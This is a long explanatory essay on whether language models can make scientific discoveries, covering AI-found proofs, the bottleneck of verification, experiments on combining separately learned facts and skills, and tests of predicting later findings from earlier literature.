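In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. One agent would need about a hundred years to work the same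 number of hours.

Credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. A proof checker can't settle this, because it tests only whether an argument is valid. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' search began from a human idea that was in no public corpus, and the result is weaker evidence of what a model can find unaided. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that speeds can become infinite without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations, as Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes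 singularity...* (November 2026).

Computer scientists had a similar surprise with the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. Many proofs that other problems are hard depend on this assumption. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), along with a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The gain is theoretical, because the exponents fall only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the method has no other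 overhead.

In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. The method uses no randomness, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

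People had come close to that result for decades. A randomised method from 1995 ran in proportional time on average. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method without randomness and proved it was as fast as any method that works only by comparing costs can be, but nobody could say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, then theirs had been running in proportional time all along, and published work had implied this for 24 years without anyone being able to derive it.

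Several of these results contradicted what most experts believed. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance says models are especially good at finding counterexamples and mentions another from this year, the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture by Anthropic's Fable 5. That conjecture concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another set. A proposed counterexample is a list of formulas that a computer can test with ordinary algebra. Counterexamples suit a search because one is enough to disprove a conjecture, and people tend to search least where they feel sure of the answer.

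### Where checking is slow

Tao told Patel that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck is now verification. Journals already struggle with the large number of machine-written submissions. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read, in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text.

Some ideas are slow to check even in mathematics, because their value lies in what people later do with them. Sanderson's example is group theory, the study of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the right way to study polynomial equations, but he solved no open problem with it, so a checker that rewarded only solved problems would have discarded his idea. About fifty years later, Évariste Galois developed it in papers that reviewers rejected, partly because they were unclear. Joseph Liouville saw value in Galois's notes roughly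 two decades after that, and it took about two more decades for Camille Jordan to give the theory something like its modern form.

A checker can also reward the wrong thing. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for centuries. A program that scored theories by accuracy would have rejected the better idea. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) argues more generally that no amount of search can recover a property that the evaluator ignores.

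In biology, the checking is usually done by laboratory experiment. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had confirmed, in unpublished work, that certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria by picking up tails from a variety of viruses. Asked how these pieces of DNA spread, Google's AI co-scientist ranked that explanation first among five hypotheses. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been given the group's 2023 paper, which described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. The researchers had assumed at the time that this happened only inside a single infected cell, and later found that it also happens outside cells.

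Most of the answer was therefore spread across published papers. The system still had to combine the pieces and either reject or overlook an assumption that had held the experts back. This was implied knowledge of the likely kind. The speed is misleading, because the answer could be confirmed within days only after the laboratory had spent years on the experiments. If the system had proposed the idea first, the laboratory would still have had to do those experiments, and somebody would have had to choose which of the five hypotheses to fund.

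Slow checking matters less when a large share of the proposals are good. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed to bind to chosen targets, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). At that rate, a laboratory needs about nine tests per success, and a batch of 20 independent designs has about a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. Running that many tests is practical, but running 100,000 per success would not be. However, a protein that binds its target may still be useless as a medicine.

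Choosing experiments well also helps when they are expensive. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park et al., 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, or it may attach somewhere else. Both explanations can fit the first measurements equally well, but they predict different results if the scientist adds a lot of that molecule.

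In their system a language model proposes possible equations, and a separate numerical program fits each one to the data and works out how well the data support it. The program then picks the experimental conditions x with the largest value of

I(Y; M, Θ | D),

which is the information that the outcome Y is expected to give about the right equation M and its constants Θ, given the data D so far. The model sees where the current equations fit badly and proposes new ones. Each half makes up for a weakness in the other. The numerical program can't consider an equation that nobody has proposed, and the model is a poor judge of its own proposals.

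In four sets of simulated experiments, this system made more accurate predictions and recovered the exact equation more often than several other agents built on the same model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yuh and colleagues hid the variable names and task description in three of the four sets, so the model is unlikely to have simply recalled a textbook formula. But all the experiments were simulations with known answers, so they did not test how the system handles a broken instrument or a badly posed question.

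### Novelty against usefulness

A model may also face a trade-off between novelty and usefulness before any checking starts. Schapiro and colleagues tested this with a network of invented concepts joined by labelled links. They trained small models on individual links, then asked for a path between two concepts that included certain labels and avoided others. Longer paths and paths with rarer labels counted as more novel. A path counted as useful only if it met all the requirements, and it scored higher when there were more requirements to meet. The creativity score was the average of novelty times usefulness.

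Larger models scored higher overall, but paths became less novel as they had to meet more requirements. This held for models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. Schapiro and colleagues connect this tradeoff to the finding that models propose research ideas that look original but turn out to be impractical. They say the tradeoff casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

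That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Current models are thousands of times larger than the ones tested, and the concepts were artificial. The test also scored the models' paths without giving the models a checker. Checking a path is trivial in this task, so one could generate thousands, throw away those that break a rule, and keep the most novel of the rest. The trade-off would still exist for each attempt, but it would matter much less for the final result.

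### Is it still recombination?

Even when a model only recombines what people have already written, a checker can add information by showing which combinations work. A corpus may contain all the parts of a million possible arguments without that information. A sceptic can accept every result above and still attribute them all to recombination. That is largely true of the unit-distance proof, as it is of much human mathematics, but it omits the checker's contribution.

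The size of that contribution can be measured. If a candidate has probability p of passing a test, then learning that it passed provides

log₂(1/p)

bits of information. For a one-in-1,000 candidate that is about 10 bits, while learning that it failed provides almost nothing. When a laboratory finds that one particular protein binds, these bits come from the world, and no amount of reading could have guaranteed them. The data processing inequality does not apply, because the test is a new input.

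In mathematics, the axioms already determine whether a proof is valid, so Lean adds no information in Shannon's sense. The search does add usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, because anyone can now look up a fact that nobody could extract before. If developers then train a model on the proofs that passed, its new training distribution includes arguments that no person wrote. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of RL adds abilities that the original model lacked, but the theorems are new either way.

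A model that judges its own ideas, as in Gwern's loop, has a weaker check. It uses the same weights to propose and to judge, so its judgments can sort what it already knows but can't correct an error they share with its proposals. The quality of the checker therefore limits how far a search can safely go. In most of the cases above, people also chose the question. For example, Erdős wrote down the unit-distance problem in 1946, and Bloom later put it on a list that companies could consult.

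## Whether models combine facts and skills they learned separately

If most discovery is recombination, a model that learned two facts from separate documents should be able to combine them. A sceptic would expect this to work only if the training data had already combined them. This is the first point on which the four views disagree, and a checker can't settle it, because the model has to propose a combination before anything can check it. In tests of combining facts and of combining skills, the results depend heavily on whether the model may write down its intermediate steps.

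The simplest test is a two-hop question, which takes two facts to answer. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Models usually answer correctly if they write out the middle step, but they often fail if they have to answer immediately, even when they can answer each half separately.

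Correct answers are hard to interpret too. Many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model may have learned that the two names go together without using Lennon as the link. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Even there, a model could get the answer right by guessing the United States, which is a common answer. Searching a whole corpus for items that appear together is also very difficult. Researchers can avoid both problems by making up the facts.

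### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 sets of facts, each about a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. (The names are odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token.) The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" No web page contains the answer, so a model can get it only by combining the two facts.

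For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two separate facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the middle step and once without it, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 sets, the models saw only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways, because a model that sees only one wording may memorise the sentence without learning the fact. That made 68,580 training examples.

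All four models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, learned the separate facts. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could first write out the linking fact, such as that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was about as probable as a city taken from another question, so there was no sign that these models had combined the facts in their direct answers.

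The order in which a model stores facts might explain this. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and earlier research suggests that a given fact is stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace, Showing, in layer 10. By the time it identifies Hay as the spouse, it has already passed the layer that stores the birthplace. If it writes the word "Hay", the name goes through every layer from the first, so the model can look up the birthplace in layer 10.

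If this were the only problem, accuracy should have been around 50%, much higher than it was, because facts spread at random over the layers would put about half of the pairs in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 by training only the lower layers on the marriages, then only the layers above them on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on the two-hop examples. The direct answers stayed close to chance. The researchers then added a training signal that pushed the model to represent the spouse in layer 10 of 32. The model learned to do this for the couples used in this training but not for new ones, and its direct answers did not improve.

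### Three cases in which facts do combine

The same researchers found two settings in which Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions correctly without writing any steps. In one, they put both facts in the same training document. In the other, they did no training and put both facts in the prompt, mixed with ten other sets of facts.

The same-document result may not show much combining. Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest that if Showing regularly appears a few lines after Russ, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. They also put the facts in the right order within each document because of an effect that Lukas Berglund and colleagues had named the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. For example, a model that has only read that Russ is married to Hay may not be able to say who is married to Hay. Researchers have found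 the effect in models trained on ordinary text as well as on invented facts.

The reversal curse could be an obstacle to the kind of discovery Don Swanson made. A model that starts from Raynaud's syndrome and reaches viscous blood has to recall in reverse the finding that fish oil makes blood less viscous. People state well-known facts in both directions, but an obscure result may appear in only one. A search engine doesn't have this problem, since a search for either term can find the paper.

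The third setting is the best evidence that models can combine facts internally. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created Nadia's favourite language, which the model could have learned only in its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65%. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, roughly a third of the 64% it would have scored if it had combined the two facts whenever it knew both. A memorised association cannot explain this result, because no document can have linked Nadia to Scala's creator.

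### Practice with the second fact

Experiments on much smaller models suggest why one real fact makes such a difference. In their 2024 work on "grokked transformers", Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small networks on made-up facts for far longer than it took to memorise them. The networks eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, a kind of late generalisation called grokking. But the skill did not extend to facts that had never featured in such questions.

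Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar set-up to find out which of the two facts causes the failures. They trained an eight-layer network on a large set of individual facts, and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts (the "practised" facts). The network first memorised its training questions. After more training, it answered new questions perfectly if both facts were practised. Later, it began to answer questions in which only the second fact was practised. It never learned to answer questions in which the second fact was unpractised, however long they trained it.

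When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers do little more than pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the middle item, and the upper layers have to look up a fact about it. They can do this only for facts that were used as the second step of two-hop questions in training. To check that the upper layers do little for single facts, the researchers measured how closely a simple linear formula could reproduce what those layers did. The match was nearly perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers were looking up the second fact.

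This explanation fits the larger models too. Hay's birthplace had never been the second half of a two-hop question in training, so the models failed, but ordinary text has probably given a model much practice in going from an indirect mention of Scala to facts about Scala. The explanation may also account for why forcing the layer order didn't help. That training did put Hay's birthplace in the upper layers, but the model always reached it from the written name "Hay". In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive what the lower layers produce when they are about to output "Hay", which may be quite different from what they produce when they read the name. Balesni and colleagues had guessed at a mismatch of this kind.

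If the obstacle is a mismatch between layers, running the input through the same layers twice should remove it, because the second pass can use every fact available to the first. Zhang and colleagues built a looped network that does this, and it answered all four kinds of two-hop question, including those with two unpractised facts. The small network had therefore stored the knowledge but lacked a way to use it.

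Large models follow this pattern less cleanly. According to Balesni and colleagues, Jack Lindsey and others traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found genuine two-hop steps alongside shortcuts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether large models carry out the hops in successive layers at all. Models can also sometimes infer a censored fact from hints scattered across many documents, which is evidence that they can combine separately learned text in other ways.

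### How far current models get without writing

Models are much larger now than in those experiments, but they are still weak at answering directly, without written reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested 15 open models in October 2026, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights, with their written reasoning turned off. Some questions chained real facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts. The researchers counted a question only if the model could answer each step separately.

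In the reported Wikidata results, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answering from memory, combined two facts 37% to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. Accuracy fell faster than it would if errors were independent. If the best model joined each further fact with the same 64% success rate, it would combine four facts about 26% of the time (0.64³). A model with a fixed number of layers may not have enough of them for the later lookups.

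The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 misleading chains. Every model combined two facts 100% of the time and three facts at least 94% of the time. Longer chains were harder, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 81% on four facts to 29% on six.

Even when the facts are in the prompt, models can struggle to combine them if there are several routes to follow. In another test, models saw a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. They could name a direct neighbour almost every time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each point had about three neighbours on average, so the models had several routes to follow, and they also had to exclude points only one step away.

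These figures may slightly overstate how well models combine facts from memory, because some web pages probably answer the *Jaws* question directly. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links non-neighbouring items, but they could not remove every page that mentions both. They also tested only open models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. Closed models may well do better, but there is no evidence here that the gap between using facts from memory and using facts given in the prompt would disappear.

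Models also have to learn to combine facts in a prompt, and they learn it late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and gave them about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt listed three people's birth years, named three other people who were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of those others was born. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, scored about 50%, the score a model would get if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

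### From facts to skills

Combining skills is different from combining facts, because the model has to carry out each part as well as recall something. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mostly older open models. In one task, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the two words", so the right answer for "Rich Humble" with both signs was "Proud Poor". Examples that used both signs helped the models, but examples that used only one sign made them worse at the combined task. For one model, average accuracy dropped by 7.5% as the number of single-skill examples rose from 2 to 30 per skill.

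This seems to be because the models matched the question to whichever examples looked similar and performed only the operation those examples showed. They made more wrong matches when the prompt contained more single-sign examples. Showing the intermediate steps didn't reliably help unless the researchers also marked which step each simple example belonged to. So a model that has all the parts in its prompt may still need some indication of how they fit together.

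Reinforcement learning (RL) is the obvious candidate for teaching models to combine skills they learned separately, since it rewards a correct final answer without prescribing how to reach it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that already has the separate skills can learn new ones through RL by composing them. They worked with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles every letter, the composed task is to apply one to the result of the other.

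Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. They chained small problems together so that the answer to one appeared in the next. All their models could solve the small problems, and some had also seen supervised examples that joined two of them. RL greatly improved the models that had seen joined examples on chains of three to five problems, while the other models did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' work and conclude that RL can extend a skill at combining but not create one.

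The two results may be compatible. RL makes no progress until the model first succeeds, and the chains in this experiment had at least three parts from the start. A few supervised examples with two parts might be enough to make early successes common. If so, starting RL on easier chains could have the same effect, and the supervised examples would be helpful but not necessary.

### Longer problems and new patterns

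A model that solves longer problems may only be repeating a familiar procedure more often. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses the number game Countdown to distinguish this from real recombination. The player has to reach a target number using each of a few given numbers once. For example, 8, 2 and 5 can make 9 as 8 ÷ 2 + 5, which has the pattern A ÷ B + C.

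The researchers removed this pattern from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. After RL, a model with 1.5 billion weights still used the missing patterns, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones built on it. The pattern was not strictly new, because the original model could already write such expressions. But the original model very rarely used them on puzzles where they gave the right answer, even with 512 times as many tries as training allowed. RL taught the model when the pattern was useful, which is a large part of knowing a mathematical technique.

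The model also improved on longer puzzles. It had practised on three and four numbers, and with 32 tries per puzzle it solved nearly 70% of those with five and about 40% of those with six. But the arrangement of a solution mattered more than its length. For example, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) makes 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, but a model that writes from left to right has to write "6 ÷" before it has worked out the divisor. When the smallest model produced four-number solutions of this shape, 61% were correct, compared with 88% of solutions that divided one pair of numbers by another.

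RL also does somewhat better than imitation on older tests of compositional generalisation. In one, a model that knows "jump twice" and "turn left" has to carry out "jump twice and turn left". Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared the two kinds of training on four such tests, after giving the RL models some supervised practice. RL scored higher throughout, usually by a few percentage points. On the hardest version, which uses longer commands than the training data, a Llama model's score rose from about 12% to only 23% at best. RL's advantage mostly disappeared when the models could make many tries, much as it had in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

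### Parts, wholes and coverage

Suppose a developer wants a model that can handle long tasks. It would be cheaper to train it on each part separately, because short tasks are easy to write and to mark. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether that works, using the standard ways in which programs organise data. A part might be to insert a number into a list. A whole task might start from the list 1, 2, 3 and ask for three operations in a row, counting positions from zero:

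- insert 4 at position 2, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3;
- delete position 0, which gives 2, 4, 3;
- insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

One copy of a model with 4 billion weights practised only single operations, and another practised only whole tasks. The copy trained on whole tasks improved at both, while the copy trained on single operations improved at those but gained little on whole tasks. Two models from other families showed the same pattern. The gap was widest for tasks in which several lines of work split and later rejoin. On these tasks, the copy trained on single operations performed each operation almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that training on two mathematical skills separately seldom carried over to problems that needed both.

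Part of the explanation is that errors compound over many steps, as they do in long multiplication. The rest concerns coverage, meaning how well the practice examples represent the situations that come up in the middle of a long task. He and colleagues express both in one inequality. If ε is the error rate on single operations, then under their assumptions

P(whole task fails) ≤ C × ε.

For each situation that can arise, we divide the average number of times it comes up in a whole task by its share of the practice examples. C is the largest of these ratios. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, so with 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the inequality can at best guarantee a failure rate of 20% or less.

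Poor coverage can make a model fail far more often on whole tasks. For example, a model might always fail in one situation that makes up 1% of the practice examples and get everything else right. Its error rate on single operations would then be only 1%. But if every whole task includes that situation twice, C is 200 and the model fails every time, which its scores on single operations would not reveal.

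Going from whole tasks to their parts is easier, because every whole task starts with a single operation. If a mistake in that operation ruins the final answer, a model that completes 95% of whole tasks can get it wrong at most 5% of the time. Good results on whole tasks therefore guarantee good results on parts of the same kind, but not on skills the model never practised. He and colleagues found only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills. Going from wholes to parts was also easier in a small trial in which models had to call software tools.

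This also helps explain why the RL studies disagree. A model can be very good at each skill without having practiced using one skill's output as the next skill's input. Whether RL appears to teach composition then depends on whether training, at any stage, included tasks that chain skills this way and was easy enough for the model to get some of them right.

### Joining problems on purpose

Developers can easily create that practice from existing problems. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined 12,000 existing mathematics problems in pairs. In one pair, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3. The joined version calls this sum X (here, 7), defines Y as X − 6, and uses Y in place of a number in the second problem. The model is rewarded only for the final answer, but it has to solve the first problem to get that answer right.

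Joining problems also makes them useful for training again once they have become too easy. With the form of RL used here, a model learns nothing from a problem if every try succeeds, and one small model soon reached that point on about 75% of the original problems. The table gives the average score on six tests of mathematics and general science, then the accuracy on problems made by joining three others. The models had practised joining only two.

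| Model size (billion weights) | Six tests: RL on original problems | Six tests: RL on joined problems | Gain (points) | Three joined problems: original → joined RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 3.3 | 40% → 69% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 34.9% | 3.7 | 46% → 74% |
| 14 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 4.3 | 70% → 80% |
| 30 | 29.2% | 39.7% | 10.5 | 58% → 78% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. The first three rows show only a slight trend, and the large gain in the last row comes partly from a low starting score. The 30-billion-parameter model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, scored below the 14-billion-parameter model after ordinary RL and still scored slightly lower after training on joined problems.

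The comparisons with other kinds of training are more convincing. Training the smallest model on pairs of unlinked problems lowered its average to 24.8%, below ordinary RL. Giving it the value of X in advance left the average at 28.0%, about the same as ordinary RL. An equally large set of joined problems raised it to 30.3%. The benefit therefore seems to come from working out an intermediate result and then using it. Ordinary RL also improved another model's performance on joined problems by 6.6 points, so practice with joined problems is useful but not always necessary.

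### Software that keeps each step familiar

Some of the combining can happen outside the model, in the harness, which is the software that surrounds a model and determines what it sees each time it runs. Most harnesses put everything the model has done so far back into its prompt, so a long task produces prompts unlike any in its training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that keeps the long text in a separate file. The model writes a short program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and puts the answers together. Each copy gets a small, familiar task even if the whole task is new, which the researchers call "locally in-distribution".

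They trained a 30-billion-weight model on short tasks, with and without the harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In one task, the model trained on texts of 32,000 tokens and was tested on texts of 256,000. Without the harness, it often did better on the short training tasks but lost much of that advantage on the long ones. With the harness, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with the training scores, because the program that divides a short text can also divide a long one. The method also carried over between subjects. Training the model to find texts with a similar writing style made it better at finding similar mathematics problems.

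In terms like OMEGA's, the harness turns a problem outside the training distribution into many problems inside it, which considerably weakens the sceptical view for such tasks. But this works only if the task can be split into pieces that the model can already handle. With a different harness, closer to those in ordinary coding tools, the model learned habits such as reading a fixed number of sections or writing out long lists by hand, which worked on short texts and failed on long ones.

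### Finding the path

Each successful method puts the intermediate result in a form that the next step can use. Writing out the step turns the result back into ordinary words, and putting the facts in the same prompt means the model doesn't have to look up the next one in its weights. Practice in combining trains the later step to use the earlier step's output. Today's models usually write out their reasoning, so the failures on direct two-hop questions limit discovery less than they might seem to.

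These results help answer Dwarkesh Patel's question about missed medical connections. Learning two facts from separate papers doesn't by itself lead a model to infer what they imply together. Something has to prompt it to recall both. A two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" largely does this by specifying the steps, which are to find the spouse and then the birthplace. Nobody in 1985 was asking which food corrects the blood abnormality found in Raynaud's syndrome, and anyone who had asked would already have been close to the answer.

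A harness could instead put every pair of findings into a prompt and ask the model whether they fit together. The model would then not need to recall the findings, but there would again be the problem of selecting among so many pairs. Models can sometimes find the connection themselves, as OpenAI's model did in the unit-distance proof, though even then it had Erdős's own construction as a starting point.

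## How much later knowledge was implied by earlier text

Experiments with invented facts can show whether a model combines what it has read, but not how many real discoveries someone could have made from the papers of an earlier year. To estimate that, researchers either train a program only on text from before some date or ask a finished model about experiments published after its training ended. They then compare the predictions with what scientists found.

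### Materials close to the word "thermoelectric"

The best-known test of this kind used a program much simpler than a modern language model. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues collected about 3.3 million abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and trained Word2vec on the 1.5 million that concerned inorganic materials. Word2vec gives each word a vector (here a list of 200 numbers) and adjusts the vectors to better predict which words appear nearby. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. The program treated chemical formulas like any other words and was given no separate information about chemistry.

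The researchers then ranked formulas by how closely their vectors aligned with the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. Many formulas near the top were well-known thermoelectrics. Others had never appeared in the same abstract as "thermoelectric" or any related term, and the researchers treated these as predictions. One of these, CsAgGa₂Se₄, tended to appear near words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also tend to appear near mentions of thermoelectrics. This resembles Swanson's A-B-C method, but uses many weak links instead of one strong one.

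To test the predictions, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained 18 versions of the program, each on abstracts from before a different year between 2001 and 2018, and took the top 50 predictions from each. Within five years, scientists were on average eight times as likely to have studied one of these materials as a thermoelectric as they were a random unstudied material. But chemists would not pick at random, since most thermoelectrics have a band gap. Compared with random unstudied materials that have one, the predicted materials were three times as likely to be studied. The version trained on abstracts from before 2009 had CuGaTe₂ in its top five, four years before anyone published on it as a thermoelectric. It is now one of the best thermoelectrics. Two more of the five went unstudied for eight or nine years. By 2019 nobody had studied the last two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

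This test counts a prediction as correct once somebody studies the material, even if the material performs poorly. The program may therefore have partly predicted what chemists would find interesting. A comparison with physics calculations suggests that it also identified materials likely to perform well. The top ten predictions from the full set of abstracts had an average calculated power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance, 3.6 times the average for all the candidates and 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics.

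However, "eight times as likely" is a relative rate, not the fraction of later knowledge that earlier text implied. If chemists take up one unstudied material in 100 over five years, they would take up eight in 100 of the listed materials. The rate also doesn't account for good thermoelectrics that the lists missed. The closest figure to such a fraction came from a manual search. Of the first 150 predictions from the full set of abstracts, other scientists had already studied 48, or 32%, in papers outside the collection, many of which were published in the previous two years.

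*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that Word2vec roughly summarises a table of how often each pair of words a and b appears together, compared with what chance would produce:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

The essay concludes that the method refines much older ways of counting words. This makes the result more impressive, because it means counting was enough to anticipate CuGaTe₂. The essay's other conclusion, that language models probably share the method's limits, is doubtful. Whether a proof is valid does not depend on how often its terms appear together, and models have since produced valid proofs of new theorems.

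### Choosing between two abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models against specialists on a benchmark called BrainBench. It pairs each of 200 abstracts from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered copy. The copy has the same background and methods but a different main result, for example "increases" in place of "decreases". The models and specialists had to pick the real abstract.

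The researchers did not ask the models for an answer. They measured each abstract's perplexity, which is

exp(average of −log P over its tokens),

where −log P is the same penalty that models receive in training. The abstract with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that surprised the model less, counted as its choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The experts' score rose only to 66.2% when the researchers counted just the answers from people who rated their own expertise on the item most highly. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

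If a model guesses at random whenever it can't identify the correct result, a score of 81.4% means that it identified about 63% of the results without guessing (2 × 0.814 − 1). The same calculation gives about 27% for the experts. These percentages don't measure how much of the year's neuroscience earlier papers implied, because the test supplies the question, the experiment and two possible results, leaving only a choice between the two. Scientists also write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and their wording may hint at it.

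### Harder questions and newer models

Models score much lower when the questions reveal less about the answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 31, 2025, a date chosen to be later than the models' training data. The questions were multiple choice, free response or numerical. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. These models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are far more capable than the ones tested on BrainBench, so the difference in scores must come largely from the questions.

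The experts' one clear advantage over the models in SciPredict was knowing when they could make a prediction. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as their ratings rose, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave. This suggests that earlier knowledge implies some outcomes fairly strongly, and that people can often tell which ones.

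Luo and colleagues had found that their models were more accurate when more confident. The two results may be compatible, because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues prompted the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Current models do better when the experiments are in machine learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Before seeing the results, five models predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical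 model, choosing its top-ranked idea would on average achieve √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. It also underestimated large effects, predicting a change of about 1.2 standard deviations on average when the real change was 2.

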